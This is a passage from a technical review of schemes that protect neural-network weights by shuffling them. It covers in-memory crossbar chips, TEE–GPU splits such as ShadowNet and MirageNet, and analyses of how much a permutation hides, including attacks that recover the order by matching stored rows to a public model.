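These figures also don't clearly show the overhead of the permutation itself. Che and Wang describe the 1.26 case both as DNNCloak with no pruning and as DNNCloak without the permutation format. They report the same 1.26 for hiding memory accesses alone. Either reading and decrypting the headers adds almost no overhead, or this measurement excludes it.

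### Changing the values as well

Every scheme described so far leaves the correct value of each remaining weight in memory. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that changes the values as well as their order, and ties the key to a single device.

The key comes from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental manufacturing differences, so two chips with the same design give different outputs for the same input. The vendor records some of a device's responses in advance and uses one of them as the key for that customer's copy of the network. The device recreates the key when needed and never has to store it. Temperature and voltage can alter some of the bits, so Pan and colleagues add an error-correcting code. If a customer passes the protected network to someone else, it is useless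 on the second device, because that device produces a different key.

The key sets the starting value s₀ and the constant λ of a simple formula called the logistic map:

sᵢ₊₁ = λ·sᵢ·(1 − sᵢ)

For some values of λ, the results jump irregularly between 0 and 1, but anyone with the same starting values gets the same sequence. The device computes one number for each weight and sorts the numbers, and their sorted order is the permutation. With λ = 3.7 and s₀ = 0.3, the first four results are about 0.777, 0.641, 0.851 and 0.468. From smallest to largest, they are the fourth, second, first and third, so the permutation is 4, 2, 1, 3.

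This allows the owner to shuffle single elements of a whole layer without storing a list of positions, but the device has to compute the positions instead. For the layer with 16.8 million weights, it would have to compute 16.8 million numbers, each from the one before, then sort them and store the result while it moves the weights. Pan and colleagues say the method needs less computation than standard ciphers such as AES, but they report no timings.

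After shuffling, the owner changes each weight by adding or subtracting a number taken from a second generated sequence, so a thief who found the right order would still have the wrong numbers. Pan and colleagues call this step diffusion, a term from image encryption. The owner can repeat the shuffling and diffusion several times.

Without the key, small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST) fell to about 10% accuracy, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes. As in *Chaotic Weights*, protecting only the first convolution layer lowered accuracy less. When Pan and colleagues did this to a small convolutional network, it still reached 32.21% accuracy on digits and 29.10% on clothing.

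Retraining restored much of the lost accuracy. With every layer protected and 10% of the training data, the thief brought the convolutional network back to 96.02% on digits and 80.06% on clothing, compared with 99.32% and 91.57% for the originals. The stolen weights may not have helped him, because 10% of the digit set is 6,000 labelled pictures, which may be enough to train a decent network from scratch. Pan and colleagues don't report that comparison. Retraining recovered less accuracy on harder tasks and with less data. After retraining with 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, a fully protected VGG-16 reached only 14.71%, while one with a single protected layer reached 30.06%. Pan and colleagues always shuffled the weights and changed their values together, so these results can't be attributed to shuffling alone.

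### Shuffling before compression

Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023), in *SecOComp*, use shuffling because it works well with compression. Compression exploits regularities in data, for example by giving the shortest codes to the most common bytes. Good encryption removes these regularities, so encrypted data hardly shrinks. The usual solution is to compress before encrypting, but then the two steps must run one after the other. Shuffling doesn't change how often each byte occurs, so it can come before compression without making the data much harder to compress.

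Their design first shuffles the bytes within blocks of 64, using a sequence from the logistic map. It then compresses the shuffled data and uses two more generated sequences to change the values of the compressed bytes. The circuit shuffles one block while it compresses another, so shuffling adds little delay. The small block size also helps keep that delay short.

Shrivastava and Sarangi compared their method with compression followed by AES on image networks of 2.6 to 24 megabytes. Shuffling before compression made the compression ratio 1.83% worse. In software their method was 30.4% faster, and in a circuit design for a 28-nanometre chip it took 23.5% less time and used 19.8% less area and 26.11% less power. The shuffling circuit accounts for under 1% of the area, and the compression engine for about 97%. Most of the saving in area comes from replacing AES with a much smaller circuit that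 changes the values. They have no mathematical proof that this replacement is as secure as AES, and rely on statistical tests and the absence of a known attack.

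## How is it done when the weights are never unshuffled?

On in-memory computing chips and untrusted GPUs, designers leave the weights shuffled and reorder the inputs and outputs instead. An in-memory computing chip would lose its main advantage by moving weights out of its array, and an untrusted GPU would reveal the true order to an attacker if it held the restored weights.

### Why a computing memory cannot simply decrypt

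These in-memory chips use a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column to give a weighted sum. Each crossbar row therefore corresponds to one input and each column to one output, the reverse of the weight matrix W in the earlier examples.

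The designs below mostly use resistive memory (RRAM), whose cells are a kind of memristor and keep their state without power. A small device can therefore switch off and on again without reloading the network. But the network also stays on a stolen chip, so a thief can take as long as he likes to copy it, whereas a cold-boot attacker has to copy ordinary memory before its contents fade. In *SRA*, Zhao, Zhang and Yang attribute new security problems to this persistence and to the crossbar structure.

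If the owner encrypted the weights, the chip would have to write the decrypted weights into the array before each use to keep computing in memory. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Security Enhancement for RRAM Computing System through Obfuscating Crossbar Row Connections*, object that these writes are slow, use a lot of energy and wear out the cells, which survive at most about 10^10 writes. A chip that rewrote its weights a thousand times a second would reach that limit in about four months. Cutting the power at the right moment would also leave the decrypted weights in the cells.

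### A shuffle pattern that disappears with the power

*New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, by Huang and colleagues, describes a design that keeps the shuffled weights in RRAM and the shuffle pattern in SRAM, a memory that loses its contents when the chip is switched off. The owner keeps the pattern in the cloud as a key, and the chip downloads it after the user or the chip passes an authentication check.

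The SRAM array is a permutation matrix in hardware. Each column contains a single 1, which selects one output of the previous layer and passes it to one row of the weight array. Each column therefore produces only one bit at a time, so the SRAM array doesn't need the large converters that turn a weight array's currents into digital numbers.

Huang and colleagues intend the shuffle mainly as a defence against a thief who has the chip and wants to run it. Without the key the chip gives wrong answers, so the thief can't collect useful answers to train his own network on. They use a different defence against someone who reads the cells and copies the weights to another chip. Every chip's converters have small manufacturing errors, so the owner retrains the network to suit each chip's errors. In simulations, the copied weights reached only about 40% to 70% accuracy on other chips, compared with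 about 91% on the chips they were retrained for.

The simulations used an eight-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 pictures with about 92% accuracy. With a random key, accuracy fell below 20% even when the owner had shuffled only one layer. The first layer was ruled out because its three colour channels have only six possible orders.

The pattern array is fast but large. Reordering 128 inputs takes 1.4 nanoseconds, compared with 146 for the multiplication, and uses about 23% as much energy as the multiplication. An SRAM array of this size takes up more area than the weight array and its converters combined. With two-bit weights, shuffling every layer would make the chip about 50% larger. Huang and colleagues reduce the overhead by shuffling one early layer, which has fewer channels, and by letting several weight arrays share one pattern array. They also shuffle only the two most significant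 bits of each weight. The chip stores different bits of a weight in different arrays, so the arrays with the less significant bits can receive their inputs in the ordinary order.

Because so little is protected, it matters more that an attacker cannot get close to the right key. Huang and colleagues found that a key with 64 of its 128 positions correct restored too much accuracy for the protection to be adequate. They calculate that a random guess would almost never be that good, but their calculation does not cover an attacker who improves a guess step by step.

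For layers with few channels, the owner adds fake rows to the weight array. Suppose a column should hold the weights 2, −1 and 5, and the inputs are 1, 3 and 2, so the correct sum is 2 − 3 + 10 = 9. The owner stores 5, 7, 2 and −1, where the 7 is fake. The chip sends the inputs in the order 2, 0, 1 and 3, and the sum is still 10 + 0 + 2 − 3 = 9. To create the zero, the owner adds a column with no 1 in it to the pattern array. A thief now has to find out which rows are real as well as their order, but each fake row makes the pattern array larger.

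The reordered inputs exist only on the wires between the two arrays inside the chip. Anyone who could probe both sides of the pattern array could work out the permutation by comparing the two orders. They would also recognise the fake rows because their input is always zero.

### Separating the two halves of a weight

A cell's conductance cannot be negative, so crossbar designs store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells, one in a positive crossbar and one in a negative crossbar. The negative crossbar receives the same inputs with their signs reversed. Zou and colleagues keep the rows of the positive crossbar in order and shuffle the rows of the negative one. A set of switches between the two crossbars sends each input to the right row.

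For example, the owner could store the weights 2, −1 and 5 as 6 − 4, 1 − 2 and 8 − 3. The positive column contains 6, 1 and 8, and the shuffled negative column might contain 3, 4 and 2. A thief who subtracts the negative column from the positive one row by row gets 3, −3 and 6. These values are wrong, whereas most shuffling schemes only change the order of the correct values.

This works only if a thief can't calculate the weights from the positive crossbar alone. In one standard method a thief can, because every positive cell holds a fixed middle value plus half the weight. Zou and colleagues therefore add a different random offset to each pair of cells. Crossbars with one-bit cells don't need the offsets, because the same state of a positive cell can stand for two different weights.

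The random offsets could help a thief in another way. The two cells in a pair share an offset, so their values are close whenever the weight is small. He could compare whole rows of 256 cells and match the most similar ones. Zou and colleagues calculate how many orders he would have to try by brute force, but do not consider this shortcut.

A full set of switches for 256 rows would be large. Zou and colleagues propose a smaller one that takes up 1.1% of the area and connects 16 rows at a time, though it allows fewer orders. Some chips already activate only 16 rows at once to limit the current, and the smaller set doesn't slow them down.

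The simulations used three image networks on CIFAR-10, with original accuracies of 65.13% for LeNet, 73.57% for AlexNet and 90.07% for VGG-16. With every crossbar pair protected, a thief who ignored the shuffle got an accuracy between 9.04% and 11.82%, about the level of random guessing. With one-bit cells, protecting only the most significant bit in two sensitive layers kept the thief's accuracy below 15%. With continuously adjustable cells, keeping it below 14% added 1.62% to the crossbar area for LeNet and about 0.1% for the two larger networks.

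The chip stores the key in tamper-proof memory and uses it to set the switches for each inference. Unlike in Huang and colleagues' design, anyone who holds the chip can therefore run the network, and the shuffle protects only against someone who reads the cells. The reordered inputs again stay inside the chip, at the entrance to the negative crossbar.

Later designs alter the weights in other ways. *TDPP* (2023), by Zou, Du, Kvatinsky and others, permutes both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix, whereas earlier methods permuted only one of them. *Enhancing Security of Memristor Computing System Through Secure Weight Mapping* (2022) flips every bit in selected columns instead of moving the weights, so a thief doesn't know which columns to flip back.

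### Keyed crossbars in 2025

*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) combines swapping with a change of sign. In a binarised network, every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. If the owner reverses the sign of every weight in a crossbar row, the chip can correct this by reversing the sign of that row's input, since (−w)(−x) = wx. If the owner reverses a column instead, the chip reverses the sign of that column's output.

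Reversing a column would give the wrong output when the weighted sum exactly equals the threshold. The output is +1 if the sum minus the threshold is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. A difference of zero is still zero after the reversal, so the chip would first get +1 and then wrongly turn it into −1. Rajendran and colleagues prevent this by raising the threshold of each reversed column by 2. This changes no other result, because the difference is always an even number in their networks.

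The key comes from a physical unclonable function, as in Pan and colleagues' scheme, so the chip never stores it. Reversing m rows takes m key bits, one for each row, and swapping them takes m/2, one for each pair. Rajendran and colleagues tested three combinations on a network that classified handwritten digits with 96.74% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy a thief would get without the key.

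| Changes to the weights | Key bits for three layers | Accuracy with one layer protected | Accuracy with three layers protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap and reverse rows | 2,712 | 9.42% to 13.3% | 10.51% |
| Swap and reverse columns | 2,304 | 7.66% to 9.49% | 10.22% |
| Reverse rows, swap columns | 2,576 | 9.25% to 13.08% | 9.67% |

The owner can shorten the first two keys by a third by using the same bits for reversing and swapping. Rajendran and colleagues suggest expanding the circuit's response with a standard key-derivation function if it is too short. This gives the chip enough bits, but an attacker needs to guess only the original response, however long the expanded key is.

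All these results come from one small network on an easy task, with the stolen weights used as they are. Rajendran and colleagues did not test retraining. Every combination they tested includes both swaps and sign changes, so the results do not show how much the swaps contribute. Based on their earlier work, they estimate the extra power at under 1% of the total. They also cite a 2021 scheme by Wang and colleagues, which adds dummy weights to a crossbar, much like fake rows, to hide the size of the weight matrix.

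The chip reorders the inputs just before the crossbar and restores the order of the outputs just after it. Rajendran and colleagues assume that an attacker can read the crossbar and reverse-engineer the network's structure, but never observes the circuit that produces the key.

Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, put a keyed switching circuit between the inputs and the rows of a crossbar. It swaps rows in groups of three, which they call triplet swaps. For a 128-row array they give about 2^109 possible keys, which matches 42 groups of three rows with six possible orders each. If the circuit works this way, each row has only three possible positions.

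The switches increase the number of transistors by 2.34%. In a simulated array with 256 rows and 128 columns, protection increased the delay by 5.5% and the power by 9.8%, and reduced the column currents by 8.8%. Rahman and Burleson used made-up weights instead of a trained network because they were measuring the circuit, so they don't report accuracy with or without the key. They recommend storing the key securely and changing it periodically. Each change would require rewriting the affected rows in a new order, but occasional rewriting causes far less wear than decrypting for every use.

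### Dividing the work between a TEE and a GPU

In a phone or computer, a trusted execution environment (TEE) could in principle run the whole network and keep the weights secret. However, this can slow the network by up to 50 times, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). The network may also not fit in the TEE's memory. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used a phone development board whose TEE had 14 MB available for applications, while AlexNet takes 242 MB.

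Nearly all the computation is in the linear layers, which only multiply and add. In MobileNets, a family of small image networks, they contain about 95% of the weights and take 99% of the running time. Designers therefore run the linear layers on the GPU in disguised form. The TEE keeps the secrets needed to undo the disguise and does the small remaining steps, such as normalisation and the non-linear function f.

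In addition to shuffling, these designs add random numbers, called masks, to the activations. The TEE has to remove the masks before applying f, because it can subtract a mask's effect after a linear layer but not after f. Suppose the true value is −2, the mask is 5, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The GPU would compute f(−2 + 5) = 3, and subtracting f(5) = 5 would give −2 instead of the correct result, f(−2) = 0. With shuffling alone, the GPU could apply f, since f works on each number separately.

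### ShadowNet

ShadowNet hides the filters of each convolution in three steps before the network goes onto the phone:

1. The owner multiplies each filter by its own secret number λ and adds a random filter to it.
2. The owner puts the random filters into the layer as well. In a typical example, 64 filters become 76, of which 12 are random.
3. The owner shuffles all 76 filters and stores them outside the TEE.

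The GPU applies every filter to its input and returns 76 channels of results. The TEE can identify which channels belong together, so it subtracts the random part and divides by λ. For example, suppose the correct result at one position is 7, λ is 3 and the random filter gives 4. The GPU returns 3 × 7 + 4 = 25 in one channel and 4 in another, and the TEE computes (25 − 4) / 3 = 7. The permutation hides which channels belong together from a thief, who could otherwise subtract the random filters from the stored ones and recover every original filter except for its scale.

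Masks hide the activations between layers, because an attacker who collected a layer's true inputs and outputs could solve for its weights. The TEE adds a mask M to the input X, the GPU computes with X + M, and the TEE subtracts the result for M alone, which it computed in advance. The TEE uses a fresh mask for every layer and every inference.

In an ordinary convolution, the GPU receives masked inputs in their true order, because ShadowNet shuffles only the filters and therefore only the outputs. In depth-wise convolutions, the TEE also shuffles the masked input channels and divides each by its λ before the GPU receives them. The input to the first layer is not masked. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the phone and already knows the input and the final answer, so they protect only the model.

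On the development board's ordinary processor, protection increased the time per image by 61% for AlexNet and 221% for ResNet-44. MobileNets took 284 milliseconds longer, about 200 of which were spent loading new masks. These masks take up 37 MB, more than twice the size of the original weights. The permutation therefore accounts for little of the overhead. Most of ResNet-44's slowdown came from switching in and out of the TEE 44 times per image.

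Moving the linear layers from the CPU to the GPU made three of the protected networks only 9% to 13% faster, and it made ResNet-44 12% slower because of the extra switching. Accuracy hardly changed, and the protected MobileNets gave the same class as the originals for 99.02% of the pictures. The prototype cannot run networks with eight-bit weights, which are common on phones, because its larger transformed values easily exceed the range of the arithmetic.

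As evidence that ShadowNet is secure, Sun and colleagues show that a thief who used its disguised filters to train a copy of a small network did worse than with random filters. But the thief did not try to remove the disguise first, and Zhang and colleagues later found ShadowNet, among other designs, vulnerable to model stealing.

### MirageNet

*MirageNet* presents ConvShatter, which combines several disguises for convolution layers. The owner generates extra filters for each layer and subtracts a weighted combination of them from every true filter, leaving what the paper calls damaged filters. The owner then adds decoy filters that contribute nothing to the result, and shuffles the input channels and the filters. The TEE stores the permutations, the combination weights and the information needed to remove masks.

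During inference, the GPU applies all the filters to a masked input. The TEE removes the masks, ignores the decoys, adds the missing parts back and then restores the channel order. For example, suppose the correct result is 7, and two extra filters with weights 0.5 and 0.25 give 4 and 8. The damaged filter gives 7 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 3, and the TEE recovers the correct result by computing 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 7.

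The design uses the same combination weights for every filter in a layer so that the TEE can calculate the missing part only once and add it to all the outputs. But the owner then subtracts the same amount from every filter, so the difference between two damaged filters is the same as between the two originals, apart from the order of their channels. The design's security therefore depends more on the decoys and the permutations than one would expect from the number of steps.

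The protected networks matched the originals' accuracy to two decimal places in all twelve combinations of four image networks and three datasets. The speed figures are only for AlexNet, which processed 5,860 CIFAR-10 images per second with protection, compared with 7,975 for the baseline that divides the work between TEE and GPU. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 5,543 and 8,029. On average, the protected network ran at about 71% of the baseline speed, compared with 56% for GroupCover, an earlier obfuscation method. For latency, *MirageNet* reports only that the TEE needs less than a millisecond per layer.

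These results are preliminary because the paper is visibly unfinished. Its abstract gives a 16% reduction in overhead, followed by a note to insert the actual value. The paper also describes the masks inconsistently. The preparation step creates one mask and calculates its correction, but the inference step draws a new mask for every input and still subtracts the stored correction, which would not match the new mask.

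It is also unclear whether the TEE or the GPU reorders the inputs. The permutations are supposed to stay in the TEE, so the GPU should receive inputs that are already masked and shuffled. Yet the implementation section describes the permutation step as CUDA code, which runs on NVIDIA GPUs. If the untrusted GPU did the reordering, an attacker watching it would see the secret order.

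## How much does a permutation hide?

All these designs, whether they restore the weights or reorder the inputs and outputs, rely on a thief being unable to find the right order. Designers usually support this by counting the possible orders. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1 ways to order n different items, a number that grows so quickly with n that trying them all soon becomes hopeless.

Cryptographers express such counts in bits. A secret of k bits has 2^k equally likely values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. A random order of n items is worth log₂(n!) bits:

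| Items shuffled | Possible orders | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weights of a 3×3 kernel | 362,880 | 18.5 |
| 64 rows | about 10^89 | about 296 |
| 512 rows | about 10^1166 | about 3,875 |

The standard cipher AES uses keys of 128 to 256 bits, and 35 items can be shuffled into more than 2^128 orders. Even a narrow layer therefore looks safe if we judge by the number of possible orders.

### Why the count is only an upper bound

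The thief would face this much work only if every order were equally likely and he learned nothing from a guess until he had the whole order right. Most published schemes don't meet these conditions.

An owner who generates the order from a short key can produce at most one order per key. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. Lin and colleagues also accept this rule, called Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker therefore only needs to search the possible keys. Goldstein and colleagues' 32-bit key allows about 4.3 billion sets of swaps, even in a layer whose 512 filters can be ordered in about 2^3,875 ways. A computer that tested a thousand keys per second would try them all in 50 days.

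Different keys can also produce the same permutation. Pan and colleagues get their permutation by sorting the results of the logistic map. In *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, Li and Lo (2009) examined an image cipher that does the same, and they point out that starting values of x and 1 − x give identical sequences. In the earlier example with λ = 3.7, a starting value of 0.7 therefore gives the same permutation as 0.3. This shortens the effective key by only one bit, but Li and Lo also object that the map is not a good source of random numbers.

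The thief may also be able to work out the order one part at a time. The 2^109 keys of Rahman and Burleson's crossbar circuit come from 42 separate groups of rows, each with six possible orders. The thief has no chance if he has to guess all the groups together, but if he can test one group at a time, he needs at most 42 × 6 = 252 tests.

To do that, he needs a way to tell a partly correct order from a wrong one, and he can use the network's accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' tests, shuffling only a quarter of the kernels in a late layer of ResNet-18 reduced accuracy modestly. This suggests that accuracy recovers well before every kernel is back in place. A thief with some labelled pictures could try small changes to the order and keep those that raise accuracy.

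Equal weights reduce the count further, since swapping them changes nothing. In a binarised network, where each weight has one of two values, a 3×3 kernel has at most 126 different arrangements instead of 362,880.

### The odds for a DNNCloak kernel

Che and Wang understate the strength of their scheme. They give the chance of restoring an m×m kernel as 1/m!, which is 1 in 6 for a 3×3 kernel, but that is the chance of guessing the order of three whole rows. Their format permutes all m² weights individually, so the correct figure is 1/(m²)!, or 1 in 362,880 for a 3×3 kernel. For an 11×11 kernel, their formula gives about 1 in 40 million, while the correct figure is about 1 in 2^667.

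Even so, 362,880 is a small number for a computer. Che and Wang note that their figure is for a single kernel and conclude that reordering the kernels is impossible. This is true if the thief has to get every kernel right at once, since specifying the arrangement of a layer with 512 × 512 kernels would take about 4.8 million bits. But if he can find a way to test one kernel by itself, he can try all its arrangements almost instantly and move on to the next. With small kernels, the scheme's security therefore depends on him having no such test.

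Pruning, which accounts for much of DNNCloak's speed, makes the search easier. In Che and Wang's example, the owner drops three of the nine weights. The dropped weights are all zero, so their order doesn't matter, and 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 60,480 arrangements remain. Dropping five weights leaves only 3,024.

### How many keys the cat map has

For *Chaotic Weights*, the number of possible orders hardly matters, because the cat map can produce very few of them. Specifying an arbitrary order of the 4,096 kernels in a 64×64 square takes about 43,000 bits, but repeating the cat map eventually brings every kernel back to its starting place, after which the same orders recur. In the earlier 4×4 example, the kernel at (0, 2) moves to (2, 0), then to (2, 2), and then back to (0, 2). The other 15 kernels are also back in place after three steps.

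The earlier formula for τ steps shows that every kernel is back in place when f₂τ is divisible by S and the Fibonacci numbers on either side of it, f₂τ₋₁ and f₂τ₊₁, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by S. For S = 64, this first happens at τ = 48. Step 49 then gives the same order as step 1, so the owner can choose from only 47 useful values of τ, a choice that carries less than six bits of information.

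Other square sizes have different periods, but none is long. *A review of cryptosystems based on multi layer chaotic mappings* (Bhowmik, 2022) cites a theorem by Dyson and Falk that the period for a square of side N never exceeds 3N. It reaches 3N only when N is twice a power of five, such as 10, 50 or 250. Many periods are much shorter. One of the keys that Lin and colleagues tested on VGG-16 has S = 48, for which the period is only 12. With this square, τ = 12 or τ = 24 would leave the network unshuffled, although Lin and colleagues concluded that an owner can choose τ freely because they found that it made little difference to the damage. Their accuracy test would reject such a key, so an owner has to run that test on any key they choose.

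The general form of the map has two more whole numbers, p and q, and sends (x, y) to

(x + p·y, q·x + (pq + 1)·y) mod S

Lin and colleagues set p and q to 1 to use the Fibonacci shortcut. Choosing secret values instead would help only a little. Behrends and Fiedler prove that the limit of three times the side holds for all two-dimensional maps of this type, so for S = 64, each of the 4,096 pairs of p and q allows at most 192 steps. That gives fewer than 800,000 combinations, or about 20 bits.

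Lin and colleagues estimate that a thief would need at least 6.8 × 10^14 trials to break a protected VGG-16, or about 49 bits. At one second per trial, this would take 21 million years. They calculate the number of trials by multiplying 2^13 possible choices among the 13 convolution layers by 305² × 305² × 10, where 305 is the average number of channels and 10 is an assumed number of values for τ.

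The factor 305² × 305² doesn't match the key, which contains only one number, S, for the size of each square. Suppose the owner shuffles one layer, as Lin and colleagues do in most of their experiments. There are 13 layers to choose from, S is at most 512, and τ has at most 3S different effects, so there are fewer than 5.2 million keys. At the same one second per trial, a thief would need about two months to try them all. Lin and colleagues regard one second as a conservative assumption because a full validation run takes minutes, but a few dozen labelled photographs are enough to distinguish a network that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 1% of the time.

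Shuffling three layers raises the limit to about 64 bits if the thief has to find all three settings together. But the GoogLeNet results suggest that he might be able to find them one at a time. His accuracy was higher when fewer layers were shuffled, so undoing one layer correctly may improve accuracy enough for him to notice. Each search would then be about as short as the search for a single layer.

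### What shuffling leaves visible

Even a thief who cannot find any part of the order learns something from the stored weights. A good cipher reveals nothing about a message except its length. In the usual test, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the owner encrypts one, and the attacker has to say which. With a good cipher, he can do no better than guess at random. Every form of shuffling fails this test, because the attacker can choose a layer full of zeros and another full of ones, which shuffling leaves unchanged. Li and Lo note the same weakness in the image cipher they studied, which does not alter a completely black or white picture.

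Shuffling a layer's individual weights still reveals its exact histogram (how often each value occurs), its sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Lin and colleagues present the unchanged distribution as an advantage, since a thief cannot work out the order from the weights' statistics. A histogram does not contain positions, but encryption would hide the histogram too.

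Shuffling whole rows reveals much more, because each row stays intact. It also leaves the matrix W^T W unchanged. If the stored matrix is W' = PW, then

W'^T W' = (PW)^T (PW) = W^T P^T P W = W^T W

because P^T P = I. To get the entry in row i and column j of W^T W, one multiplies columns i and j of W number by number and adds up the products. Moving the rows only changes the order in which one adds them.

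In the earlier example, W has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 0), and W^T W has the rows (17, 4, 2), (4, 10, 3) and (2, 3, 5). Swapping rows 1 and 3 of W gives exactly the same result. From this matrix, a thief can calculate the length of the layer's true output for any input x, before f and without any bias, since

|Wx|² = x^T (W^T W) x

For x = (1, 2, 3), this gives 166, which is 7² + 9² + 6². He can calculate the distance between the outputs for two inputs in the same way, so he can tell which inputs the layer gives similar outputs for.

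If the owner shuffles the columns instead, W W^T stays the same, by the same argument. If the owner shuffles both rows and columns, the entries of W^T W and W W^T move. But each row and column of W still contains the same numbers in some order, and W keeps the same singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions.

These remnants can be enough to identify a model. In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained 20 copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, from different random starting points. They fingerprinted each copy by its sorted list of first-layer column norms, which stays the same when rows or columns are shuffled. The fingerprints distinguished all 190 pairs of networks.

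They then fine-tuned five of these networks, making three new versions of each. Fine-tuning means training an existing network a little more, usually for a new task. They matched all 15 versions to the right parent using the column norms of three layers. The difference was even clearer in ResNet-50, where fine-tuning moved the fingerprint by a distance of 1.38, while a separately trained version of the network was 1,106.43 away.

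Kim and Lee collected these numbers by sending chosen inputs to an encrypted inference service that returns each layer's outputs in shuffled order. A thief who copies the weights from memory with their rows and columns shuffled can calculate the norms directly. Element shuffling and the cat map break up the columns, so the thief would have to use statistics of the whole layer instead. Kim and Lee did not test whether those statistics work as a fingerprint.

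A fingerprint can help the thief train a working network, though it doesn't give him one. When Kim and Lee trained an imitation of a network on its answers, adding the leaked column statistics improved the imitation's accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points.

### What a thief could do with known weights

Shuffling has a longer history in image encryption, where many ciphers only move a picture's pixels around. Cryptanalysts have broken such ciphers with a known-plaintext attack, in which the attacker has a few original pictures and their shuffled versions. A pixel with the value 37 can only have moved to a place where the shuffled picture also has a 37. This leaves many candidates, but a second picture shuffled in the same order rules out most of them, and a third rules out most of the rest.

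In *A general quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks* (2004, revised 2008), Li, Li and colleagues calculated that an attacker can recover at least half of the pixels on average from a number of pictures proportional to log_L(MN), where each picture has M × N pixels with L possible values, all equally common. Li and Lo later made the attack much faster by sorting the positions into a tree instead of comparing lists of candidates.

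Li and Lo tested their attack on a cipher that shuffles the individual bits of a picture. A 256 × 256-pixel picture has 524,288 bits, and by their formula the attack needs about 20 known pictures. With 20, they recovered only 35.8% of the pixels exactly, yet most of the picture was recognisable, partly because many of the wrong pixels had nearly the right shade.

An attacker who can choose the pictures does even better. Jolfaei, Wu and Muthukkumarasamy (2016), in *On the security of permutation-only image encryption schemes*, prove that for pictures of M × N pixels with L shades, log_L(MN) chosen pictures, rounded up, always reveal the whole permutation, however the cipher generates it. For 256 × 256 pixels and 256 shades, that is two pictures. The attacker can set each pixel's shade to its row number in the first picture and its column number in the second. If the same position in the two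 shuffled pictures contains 12 and then 200, its pixel came from row 12 and column 200.

The same calculation applies to weights. If an attacker could choose the weights of three layers and see them all shuffled in the same order, he would learn the complete order for a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 eight-bit weights, even though specifying that order takes hundreds of millions of bits. If the owner shuffled only whole rows, one known layer would nearly always be enough, because two rows of 4,096 weights are very unlikely to be identical.

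Lin and colleagues dismiss these attacks because the thief has only the shuffled weights. They are usually right, and a thief who already knew a model's true weights wouldn't need the permutation anyway. Recovering an image cipher's key is useful because the same key also protects the next picture, whereas an owner may use a weight permutation for only one model. Known weights therefore help a thief only if they reveal something about weights he doesn't know.

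Goldstein and colleagues' scheme uses the same key for every layer, so a thief who recovers it from some layers can unshuffle the rest. Suppose the owner fine-tunes only the later layers of a public model. The thief could compare the early layers with the public ones, see which filters the owner swapped, and read off the key bits. DNNCloak is safer in this respect because it gives each kernel its own order. If the owner draws these orders independently, knowing one doesn't help a thief work out the others.

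Independent orders don't help if the owner fine-tuned the whole network from a public one. The public weights are then an approximate copy of every layer, and the thief could identify the public model with a fingerprint like Kim and Lee's. He could then find the stored row most similar to each public row and move it to the public row's position. If the matches are right, he recovers the order and the small differences from the public weights, which are what the owner wanted to protect.

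## Has anyone recovered the permutation or done without it?

Researchers have recovered secret permutations almost completely, and within seconds, for networks fine-tuned from a public model. Other attacks send chosen inputs to a layer or retrain the stolen weights as they are, without recovering the permutation.

### Matching stored rows to a public model

Fine-tuning can change what a network does while hardly changing its weights. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues measured this with three transformers and four datasets. They treated each row of W, the weights that produce one output, as an arrow and compared its direction before and after fine-tuning. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. A fine-tuned row was 0.0006 from the public row it came from, 0.80 from the next-closest public row, and 0.995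 from a random one.

Wang and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned network still relies on the public network's general abilities, so training cannot move the weights far. They also cite findings that fine-tuning updates have a simple mathematical form called low rank. But a low-rank update can still be large, so the measured distances are better evidence that the weights stay close to the public ones.

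Some designs shuffle the rows and also multiply each one by a secret positive number, but neither step changes a row's direction. In the earlier example, the public W has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 0). Suppose a thief finds the stored row (3.9, 1.2, 0.1). The cosine of its angle with the third public row is 0.998, compared with 0.45 for the first and 0.29 for the second, so it belongs in third place. The cosines would be the same if the owner had tripled the stored row's length.

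In a large layer, two public rows may both be closest to the same stored row, though only one of them can match it. Suppose public row A has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with stored row 1 and 0.80 with stored row 2, while public row B has 0.85 and 0.20. Pairing A with 1 and B with 2 gives a total of 1.10, while pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.65, so the second pairing is the better guess.

Finding the pairing with the highest total is called an assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, solves it for n rows in a number of steps roughly proportional to n³. For 512 rows, n³ is about 134 million, while the rows have about 10^1166 possible orders. The thief doesn't have to search these orders because he can use the public model to judge each row separately.

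Wang and colleagues' attack, ArrowMatch, uses a simpler rule, giving each stored row the position of its nearest public row. It then rescales the row to match the public row's length and briefly trains the resulting network. The thief gets labelled data for this training by querying the protected model. Wang and colleagues limited this data to less than 1% of the amount used to train the original.

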